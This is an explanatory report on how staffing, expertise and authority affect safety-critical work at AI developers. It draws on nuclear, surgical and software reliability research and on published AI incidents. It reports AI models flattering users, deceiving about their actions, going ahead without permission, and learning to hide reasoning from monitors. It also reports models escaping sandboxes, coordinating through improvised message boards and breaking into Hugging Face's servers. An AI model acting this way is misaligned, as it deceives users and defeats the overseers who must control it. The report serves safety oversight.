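# Staffing and expertise of safety-critical teams at AI developers

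## Which teams at an AI developer are safety-critical?

An AI developer is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are also frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable models of the day. A team at an AI developer is safety-critical if a mistake by one of its members, or an unfilled post, could let a serious hazard from a model go unnoticed or uncorrected. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. The company tracks four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model.

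Developers explain how they assess and limit such risks in published policies called safety frameworks. These policies cover tests, thresholds and approvals in detail but include little about the people who carry them out. A test is of little use unless it is well designed and someone can interpret the result. How much the skill and number of these people matter depends partly on the work they do.

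### From training run to release

Engineers collect and filter vast amounts of text, code and images, then use them to train a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Researchers then shape the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The people who write the tasks and graders strongly influence what the model learns, including whether it learns to cheat.

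Other staff run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Employees usually use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for three stages: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and defences against misuse at scale once the public has it. OpenAI conducts a safety review between stages. After release, engineers keep the model running on servers while investigators look into signs of abuse.

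Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers commonly use in aviation, rail and defence, is a better guide than job titles to which of these people are safety-critical. The analyst draws a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, and the commands they give. For each command, the analyst asks what harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

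*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies this method to an imagined AI agent that works inside a developer and has access to confidential code. One of the commands it examines is the order to shut the agent down. The team that holds this order could fail to act while the agent sends code out, stop the agent for no reason, stop it too late, or leave it off long after fixing the problem. In another part of the analysis, a human reviewer approves a malicious piece of work as trustworthy. The analysis identifies possible failures but does not estimate their probabilities. The method has some track record in ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The same method can be used to examine any job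 at a developer by asking what happens if the person does nothing, does the wrong thing, or does the right thing too late.

### The teams and what they need to know

Dangerous-capability evaluators try to find out whether a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example. They can't build the weapon to test this, so they use proxies such as exam-style questions and simulated tasks. The work requires machine-learning skill to draw out everything the model can do, and knowledge of virology, chemistry or computer intrusion to write the tasks and judge the answers. Few people have both. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better tools and prompts. If a team prompts the model poorly and mistakes a low score for the limit of its abilities, the developer could release a dangerous model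 with inadequate safeguards.

A safety-critical team's task matters more than its name. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. To know whether the work still gets done, an outsider has to find out who now runs the tests and who reads the results.

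Alignment researchers work on making models behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. They mainly need expertise in machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, and they need to be skeptical of results that look good. OpenAI recommends in its September 2026 guidelines that staff check training data by hand as well as with AI agents, to remove tasks on which a model can score well by cheating, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company also wants automated graders kept away from the model's step-by-step reasoning, for a reason that people new to the field can easily miss. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, and the monitors that read this reasoning lose their value. A single researcher could cause this by connecting the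 wrong data to a grader, and the model would look better behaved afterwards.

Safeguards staff build the filters that stop a released model from answering dangerous requests, and they watch for people who get round them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists protections including automated classifiers, access controls that exempt trusted users from some filters, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. The staff need machine learning skills, enough biology or chemistry to know which requests are dangerous, and an investigator's sense of how abusers behave. An employee who grants an exemption to a convincing but fake research institute removes filters for someone likely to misuse the model. Anthropic has also set a goal that measures its own ability more directly than most goals in the published frameworks do. Its internal attempts to break the safeguards should find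 more weaknesses than all the participants in its established reward programmes can find together.

Security engineers protect the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and personnel screening among its defences. The work is demanding because the attackers may include governments and the company's own employees. If an administrator forgets to close an old account with broad access, a thief who finds it could copy the weights and bypass much of the safeguards team's work.

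Incident responders handle the alarms that monitoring systems raise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders need operational discipline, some skill in computer forensics, and enough knowledge of machine learning to understand what an agent was attempting.

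Under the rule, a responder who is unsure should stop the run, which is a sensible default. The rule helps less when a responder is confident but wrong, such as a tired engineer who mistakes a real breach for a familiar glitch. OpenAI's September guidelines added an automatic pause for alerts that nobody answers in time, but this does not address alerts that a responder misjudges. Slower problems also depend on judgement, because a researcher has to recognise a case as strange before reporting it. OpenAI's researchers report cases of misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

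The last safety-critical group is the people who decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision. No executive can master virology, computer security and machine learning at once. They need skills closer to safety engineering, because they have to weigh incomplete evidence and ask what a test could have missed. An executive who reads "no threshold crossed" in a summary without asking how long the testers had may approve a model that nobody has properly examined.

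### Safety-critical staff without the title

Counts of safety staff rarely include the engineers who run the computing systems for training and serving models. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central stop mechanism called Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. Each research job has an identity number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room rejects all the job's later requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails.

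OpenAI put the brake in the serving software because research code is scattered and changes constantly. This is a sound engineering reason, and the decision makes infrastructure engineers responsible for the brake. The 35 seconds come from a cache, which briefly stores earlier permissions so the system doesn't have to look each one up again. An engineer who lengthened the cache time to relieve a busy server could turn 35 seconds into ten minutes and consider it routine tuning.

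Network settings are just as sensitive. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a fault in the address-lookup settings to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that models had earlier got past the controls meant to isolate them, during the company's own cyber security tests.

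Release managers are the other group. They coordinate which version of the model goes live, on which products, and with which filters switched on. The obvious error is to ship a version that differs from the one the evaluators tested. OpenAI cites further training after an assessment as an example of a change that can undermine the assessment. A release manager who does not know this may see a late improvement to the model only as good news. If a developer answers the STPA questions honestly, both groups belong on the list, whatever department they sit in.

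### Number, qualification, competence and authority

Discussions of staffing often fail to distinguish between how many people a team has, what qualifications they hold, how competent they are, and whether they can stop a release.

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 questions about faults in laboratory work with viruses, and staff have agreed beforehand that 80 correct answers will trigger stronger safeguards. The model gets 60, and a competent machine-learning engineer reports that it is well below the threshold. A virologist then reads the 40 answers marked wrong and finds that 25 of them describe methods that would work but aren't in the answer key, so the score should be 85.

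More staff would not have helped, because five engineers with the same score sheet would all have reported 60. A qualification, which is a recorded sign of competence such as a degree, a licence or years of relevant work, might or might not have helped. Someone with a doctorate in biology, for example, may have spent those years on plant ecology. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a given task to a required standard, and the narrow task here is spotting correct answers that the key marks as wrong. A developer could test for it by planting such answers in a sample and counting how many a candidate finds. Mylius's imagined deployment includes a similar check, which periodically feeds staged attacks to the human reviewer as well as to the software.

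Expertise doesn't guarantee authority. A virologist may raise a valid objection, but the launch can still go ahead on schedule if nobody has to answer it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leaving the decision to people other than the experts is defensible because somebody has to weigh one specialist's concerns against another's, but it works only if those people understand the objections they overrule.

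OpenAI has since moved some authority closer to the people with expertise. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, lists the steps. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must reply. The argument then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, who can each veto the run. The writer of the dissent has no veto. The guidelines also apply only to training, as The Indian Express noted, and don't cover the decision to release a model.

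Authority depends on more than formal rights. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who had less power than others on a mixed team and gave way on practices they thought important. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that one reason people keep safety worries to themselves is the fear of seeming incompetent. These were panel remarks, and neither was about a frontier developer, but they suggest that a specialist who is only fairly sure of her reading, as the virologist might be, will find it hardest to speak up.

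Even competent people with authority can do uneven work. Operational reliability is how consistently an organisation carries out a task without error, including under time pressure and in unusual conditions. For example, Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months, and it found that this schedule led teams to test often at the expense of testing more thoroughly and developing better methods. The company did not attribute the problem to a lack of skill, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

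Work also becomes less reliable under key-person dependency, which means that nobody can do a task properly once one or a few particular people leave. If the virologist is the only employee able to read those 40 answers, and she resigns a week before the next model is due, the developer will report whatever score the answer key produces.

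## Do skill and experience make hazardous work more reliable?

Nobody appears to have measured how often safety staff at AI developers make mistakes, or whether experienced staff make fewer. Other fields have better data. Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of human error since the 1960s, hospitals count complications and deaths, and large software companies record every change to their code and the failures that follow. The evidence from these fields mostly supports the common-sense view that skill makes hazardous work more reliable, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published figures suggest. People in these fields also find out about many of their mistakes, while safety staff at AI developers often don't.

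### Nuclear power

To estimate the risk of a reactor accident, engineers need to know how often pumps and valves fail and how often operators make errors. Human reliability analysis is used to estimate the operators' error rates. An early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), gives analysts long tables of error rates for particular tasks, such as reading a meter, and takes considerable training to use. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory later developed a simpler method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the manual, NUREG/CR-6883, in 2005.

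An analyst using SPAR-H first classifies the operator's task as diagnosis or action. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong, and its nominal error rate is 0.01, or one mistake in 100 attempts. Action means carrying out a step such as throwing a switch, and its nominal rate is 0.001. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the chance of human error: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes (including plant culture and management). Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the nominal rate by all of them.

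When an operator with ordinary experience has to work out why an alarm has sounded, and conditions are otherwise normal, the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01. Low experience, which the manual defines as less than six months, multiplies that estimate by 10, to 0.1. High experience halves the original estimate, to 0.005. By these figures, a plant gains far more from replacing novices with ordinary operators than from replacing ordinary operators with veterans. Missing procedures and misleading displays have larger effects than experience, each multiplying the estimate by 50.

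Now suppose the inexperienced operator also has barely enough time (×10) and is under high stress (×2). The multipliers come to 200, and 200 × 0.01 is 2, which is impossible for a probability. The manual therefore has analysts apply a correction when three or more factors are unfavourable. If N is the nominal rate and P is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = (N × P) / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

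With N = 0.01 and P = 200, this is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction multiplies the odds of an error by P, instead of its probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and 200 times that is about 2 to 1, so the operator gets the diagnosis wrong about two times in three.

The rule can lower the estimated chance of failure when conditions get worse. Low experience and scarce time are only two unfavourable factors, so the analyst multiplies without the correction and gets 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, or certain failure. If the operator is also under high stress, the correction applies and the estimate drops to 0.67, even though stress doesn't make a novice more reliable. These figures come from the method's calculation rules, not from observations in a control room.

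In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007), who included one of the method's designers in Blackman, traced the multipliers to their sources. Most come from the THERP handbook of 1983. Where THERP had nothing suitable, the designers borrowed from other methods or relied on expert judgement, especially for multipliers that give credit for good conditions. Boring and Blackman say that this approach doesn't guarantee valid estimates.

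The multiplier for low experience is one of the less well-supported ones. For diagnosis, SPAR-H uses 10, while the matching THERP figure is 2. In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, the 10 came from a THERP entry for novices under heavy stress. An analyst who multiplies by 10 for inexperience and again by 2 for stress may therefore count some of the stress twice. The designers later used their own judgement to cut the multiplier for actions from 10 to 3, but left the one for diagnosis at 10.

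Using a multiplier of 2 for inexperience instead of 10 lowers the hurried and stressed novice's chance of a wrong diagnosis from 0.67 to 0.29. By the same formula, an operator with ordinary experience has a chance of 0.17 in the same conditions. So inexperience either quadruples the chance of a wrong diagnosis or somewhat less than doubles it, depending on which handbook the analyst uses. Boring and Blackman add that the factors may not be independent and may not multiply in the way the method requires. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) were still working on that problem fifteen years later, in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

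SPAR-H is best read as a record of what specialists believe about operator error, though part of it rests on older data. These specialists believe that inexperience increases errors most when people are short of time and under stress. Similarly, in THERP, novices and skilled operators perform equally well when stress is very low, but novices make about twice as many errors as skilled operators when it is high.

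### Medicine

Hospitals record thousands of outcomes, so researchers can compare skill with results directly. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, had 20 surgeons in Michigan each submit one video of themselves doing a gastric bypass, a keyhole operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose work they were watching. The average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in an externally audited register, after adjusting for each patient's risk.

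Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated surgeons also took longer (137 minutes against 98), and their patients needed a second operation about twice as often. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, but this difference is based on very few deaths, about seven against one if the patients were spread evenly across the four quarters.

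All 20 surgeons were practising specialists in the same operation, so their degrees and licences would probably not have revealed the nearly threefold difference in complications. An hour or two of video revealed it to people who knew what to look for. This is strong support for judging competence separately from qualifications. However, the study is small, with only five surgeons in each quarter. The surgeons picked their own videos, and patients were not randomly assigned to them. Better surgeons may also work with better teams. Birkmeyer and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

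Later work narrowed the finding. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with how their patients fared after sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach but leaves the gut in place. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated group, 6.4% for the middle and 5.5% for the bottom, a difference that chance could easily explain. The top-rated surgeons' patients were no safer than the bottom group's, even though the top-rated surgeons worked faster and did more than twice as many weight-loss operations a year. Skill in one operation may carry over poorly to another, or the sleeve operation may be simple enough that extra skill makes little difference. In either case, a rating on one task is a poor guide to errors on another.

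Skill also mattered more for some outcomes than for others. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) found that a year after a bypass, patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost about as much of their excess weight (67%) as patients of the worst-rated (69%). A letter to the journal that published the original study, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), noted that that study's result may not hold for other kinds of surgery, because surgeons perform the bypass in a fairly standard way. Reviewers can rate a video reliably when they agree on what good work looks like, and such agreement is less certain for a new kind of task.

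In a much larger study, *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals, and surveyed 26,516 nurses about their workload and education. About 1.3% of the patients died in hospital within 30 days of admission. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death, and each ten-point increase in the percentage of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7% lower odds.

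Aiken and colleagues combine the two figures in an example. One hospital has six patients per nurse and 60% of its nurses hold degrees, while another has eight patients per nurse and 30% with degrees. To compare the first with the second, the odds of death are divided by 1.068 for each of the two fewer patients per nurse and multiplied by 0.929 for each of the three 10-point increases in the share of nurses with degrees. The odds at the first hospital are therefore about 0.70 times those at the second. If the second had the average death rate, the first would lose about four fewer patients in every 1,000. The researchers also tested whether education mattered more where nurses had heavier workloads, and found no significant evidence that it did.

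The result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. When Aiken and colleagues adjusted only for differences between countries, neither staffing nor education was associated with deaths (odds ratios of 1.005 and 1.000). The association appeared once they also accounted for how ill the patients were, what surgery they had and what kind of hospital they were in. This may be because large teaching hospitals have better staffing but also take sicker patients, which would hide the benefit until those differences were accounted for. But a finding that appears only in the full model is more likely to be distorted by factors the researchers did not measure. They also could not link individual patients to the nurses who cared for them, and the data come from roughly one point in time, so the study cannot show that hiring more nurses would have prevented the deaths.

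The model includes both staffing and education, so the result for each holds with the other kept constant. A hospital with highly educated but overworked nurses still does worse than one where equally educated nurses have fewer patients. The virologist in the earlier example would face the same problem if she had to read the output of eight models in the time she needs for six.

### Software

Software engineering is the closest of these fields to the work of an AI developer, and partly overlaps with it. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they recorded how many people had changed it and each person's share of the changes. They classed anyone with less than 5% of the changes as a minor contributor and took this as a sign of low expertise in that component.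 They compared these measures with the number of failures before and after release.

*Don't Touch My Code!*, Wilson's (2011) review of the paper, reprints the correlations, which are on a scale from −1 to 1. In Vista, the number of minor contributors had a correlation of 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures afterwards. In Windows 7, the figures were 0.93 and 0.25. The 0.25 was low partly because many components had no reported failures yet. In three of the four comparisons, the number of minor contributors correlated more strongly with failures than anything else Microsoft measured, including the size and complexity of the code. The link remained after the researchers controlled for such measures. Components in which one person made a large share of the changes had fewer failures in Vista, but in Windows 7 the correlation with failures after release was close to zero.

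A minor contributor may be an excellent engineer who works mostly on something else, but she lacks knowledge of this component, such as which other parts depend on it and why an odd-looking line is there. Years in the profession would not give her that knowledge. Bird and colleagues recommend that minor contributors talk to developers who know the component well before changing it, and that those developers review the changes with extra care.

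The correlations don't show what causes what. A component with many bugs attracts people from other teams to fix them, which would produce the same pattern even if those people caused none of the bugs. The total number of contributors also had almost the same correlations as the number of minor ones, so part of the problem may be the difficulty of coordinating many people. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found links between ownership and failures in Windows, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox, but the links differed in strength. According to *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later replication at Microsoft, work on open-source projects cast doubt on whether ownership affects quality in general.

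The evidence on staff departures is also mixed. In 2010 Audris Mockus studied a large software project and found that customers reported more defects in code that people had recently left. In a review, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, Aranda (2011) explains that newcomers did not seem to add defects, perhaps because they start on simple tasks. Code complexity mattered more than any change in staff, but measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

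Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated Mockus's analysis on Google's Chrome browser and got partly opposite results. Lower expertise was again associated with more defects, but once they allowed for the number of people who shared each part of the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. The setting may explain some of the difference. Mockus studied telephone-switching software at Avaya while the company was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, whereas the Chrome team was growing quickly. A growing team can plan handovers and has enough people to take over the work, while a shrinking company may lose both the only person who understood a piece of code and the people who could have learned it from them. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the studies also differ in that the Chrome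 study measured whole directories of code while Mockus measured single files.

Staff turnover can also hurt a team's performance even when everyone who remains is competent. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) used project records from an Indian software services company and found that teams performed better when their members had worked together more often. Years in a particular role also helped, but years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance. These results suggest that an experienced engineer who moves into model evaluation is closer to a beginner than her CV indicates, and that a team of strong recruits will perform less well if they have just met. The study covers a single company, and managers may have kept successful teams together, which would make familiarity look more useful than it is.

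### Why skilled staff still have accidents

These studies count common failures such as software faults and surgical complications, not disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the worst accidents are different. He looked at two properties of hazardous technology. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. Perrow held that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident, however good the staff are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

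His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A light on the control panel suggested the valve was shut, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. When the operators, who were licensed and trained, saw the water level rising in one part of the system, they cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. They did this because their training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, so more of the same training might have made them do it faster.

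Perrow also saw a conflict in how to organise such work. Workers on the spot need freedom to improvise when unforeseen interactions occur, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. He thought no organisation could fully provide both, and concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do hazardous work reliably. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Very young crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, and much of the crew leaves every few years. Such turnover would be dangerous if the work depended on a few key people, but the researchers found that constant training spread knowledge across the crew. They also found that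 several people watched each critical step, and that even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a hazard. The crew followed the chain of command in routine periods, but when things got busy, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this deference to expertise and made it one of their principles for high-reliability organisations, alongside a preoccupation with small failures.

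This partly answers Perrow, because carriers combine central control and local judgement by switching between them, and their crews practise the switch. But the evidence is limited. The researchers picked organisations with good records and described what they did, without comparing them with similar organisations that had failed, so they have no comparative figures like the surgeons' 14.5% and 5.2%. Perrow's theory also has a weakness, which is that it's hard to disprove, because a long period without an accident can always mean that the accident hasn't happened yet.

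Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. He found a long list of close calls, even though the military's discipline, training and money should have made it an easy case for the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped the planes on the runway. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes, which kept others from learning from them.

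The two schools disagree less about learning than their reputations suggest. Skilled people can handle a surprising amount of complexity if they can learn from earlier mistakes. Carrier crews perform thousands of landings and see at once when one goes badly, so they can correct a bad habit before it kills anyone. The operators at Three Mile Island could have had more help of this kind. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors saw the danger, but their warning did not reach the Three Mile Island crew.

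### What carries over to AI developers

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion about individuals. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed over whether to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it can be trusted only when the work contains regular patterns and people have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Where either condition is missing, experts become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. Safety-critical tasks at an AI developer vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

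Infrastructure engineers are the best placed to learn from experience, because a bad change to the serving software usually causes visible trouble within hours and the engineer can find out what she did. The software studies apply to them almost directly. Someone who rarely works on OpenAI's central stop mechanism but changes its cache time is the kind of minor contributor that Bird and colleagues worried about, and their remedy, review by a person who knows the component, takes little effort. But unlike a slow server, a slow emergency stop goes unnoticed until someone needs it, so engineers learn about such faults beforehand only if the company tests the stop regularly.

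Incident responders' work looks most like that of reactor operators. The nominal error rate in SPAR-H comes from THERP's estimate for control-room staff diagnosing an event within 30 minutes, which is also the time OpenAI gives its responders to establish that an alarm is false. This shared time limit makes the rate look more transferable than it is, because reactor operators rehearse known faults in simulators and have written procedures for many of them, while a responder may face behaviour that no model has shown before. If the procedures for that behaviour are incomplete, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 20, which raises it from 0.01 to 0.2 even for an operator with ordinary experience. The 0.2 figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate on an AI company's night shift, but the ordering of the factors is plausible. It suggests that a developer could improve reliability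 as much with better procedures and clearer displays as with more experienced responders.

The nurse study is also relevant to responders, who, like nurses, look after many things at once and give each alarm less attention as the number of alarms per person rises. Adding staff should help with this load, but it would help less with a task such as designing a test for a new biological hazard, where the difficulty is knowing what to ask.

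AI developers have one advantage over nuclear plants. A reactor needs cooling long after the operators shut it down, but a paused training run needs no such attention. In Perrow's terms, training is less tightly coupled than a reactor, so a team that is unsure can pause to take more time, although the delay costs money and is awkward to explain. The advantage disappears once the weights have left the company, since nobody can recall a copy.

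Dangerous-capability evaluators get the poorest feedback. A surgeon who cuts badly sees the patient bleed, but when an evaluator prompts a model badly, the low score looks like good news. The developer releases the model, and most likely nothing terrible happens, either because the model was harmless or because nobody with bad intentions found out what it could do. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart. Aiken and colleagues had 5,381 deaths from which to estimate the effect of staffing. AI developers will hopefully never have as many catastrophes to analyse, but this also means that an evaluator can gain years of experience while repeating the same mistake.

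Safety teams' work also keeps changing, and skill at one task may not carry over to another. The Michigan surgeons' skill ratings did not predict their results in a related operation on the same organ. An evaluator who learned to draw out the full abilities of a chatbot may have to relearn how to do so with an agent that works for days, uses other software and behaves differently when a task looks like a test. AI tools now do some of the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, which could slow this relearning or speed it up.

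A developer can create some of the missing feedback itself. The planted answers and staged attacks mentioned earlier give staff a result they can learn from within days. The developer can also use records of what users discover after release. When outsiders get a model to do something the evaluators had concluded it could not do, the evaluators can review the original test to find out whether they ran out of time, chose weak prompts or misread an answer. Over several models, that would give the developer a rough error rate for its own team. Planted errors are limited because they resemble mistakes someone has already thought of, which are also the kind that Three Mile Island's operators had practised for.

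## What do incidents at AI developers show about skill and staffing?

AI developers sometimes publish accounts of their own failures. The accounts of six incidents between April 2025 and September 2026 are detailed enough to examine which task failed, who knew enough to catch the problem, whether anyone listened to them, how long detection took, and what the company changed. In three incidents, all at OpenAI, somebody noticed a warning sign but the work continued. In two, nobody at the company noticed the problem for weeks or longer. In the other, somebody bypassed the people who might have objected.

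### Warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, which matters when people ask a chatbot for personal advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Several changes that each looked helpful may together have weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

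OpenAI's review before release failed. The company ran automated tests, tried the model on a small number of users, and had experienced model designers spend time talking to it. The test results looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the designers said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody flagged flattery. Staff had been discussing flattery as a risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not yet produced a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI released the model based on the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

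OpenAI detected the problem quickly once the public had the model. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the problem in its own monitoring and in users' feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its designers' judgment. That is fair, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not say how often its designers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Ignoring them was careless if they rarely object, but a manager has some reason to discount their objections if they object to every second update. A developer could measure how often such warnings are right by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what users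 later report. The designers were also better at noticing a problem than at diagnosing it, and a delay of a few days might have let them work out what was wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also added tests for flattery and planned an early trial for volunteers. It did not mention hiring or training anyone, or giving the designers a veto.

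In September 2026 researchers' concerns did stop a release. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. However, the model had also scored worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, with more deception about what it had done and a tendency to go ahead without permission. The researchers had test results to support their concerns, which the GPT-4o designers didn't, so it is still unclear whether unease alone would stop a release.

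A more serious failure took place in the summer of 2026, when several models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

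The agents' activity then caused an outage on July 4. The security team opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the failed service, and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. Within days the agents had built a new one, and on July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

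OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, the victim, and did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on July 19 started the investigation that identified OpenAI's agents a day later. This identification came nine days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board.

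People at OpenAI had the knowledge needed to stop this, but it was split between teams. The team in May knew that agents were communicating and getting online, and the security team in July knew how to fix the security hole and revoke the stolen credentials. A security engineer who sees only the second part will probably treat it as a software bug. An alignment researcher who knows both parts would also ask why the models were working together to get around their restrictions, and whether they would do it again after the fix.

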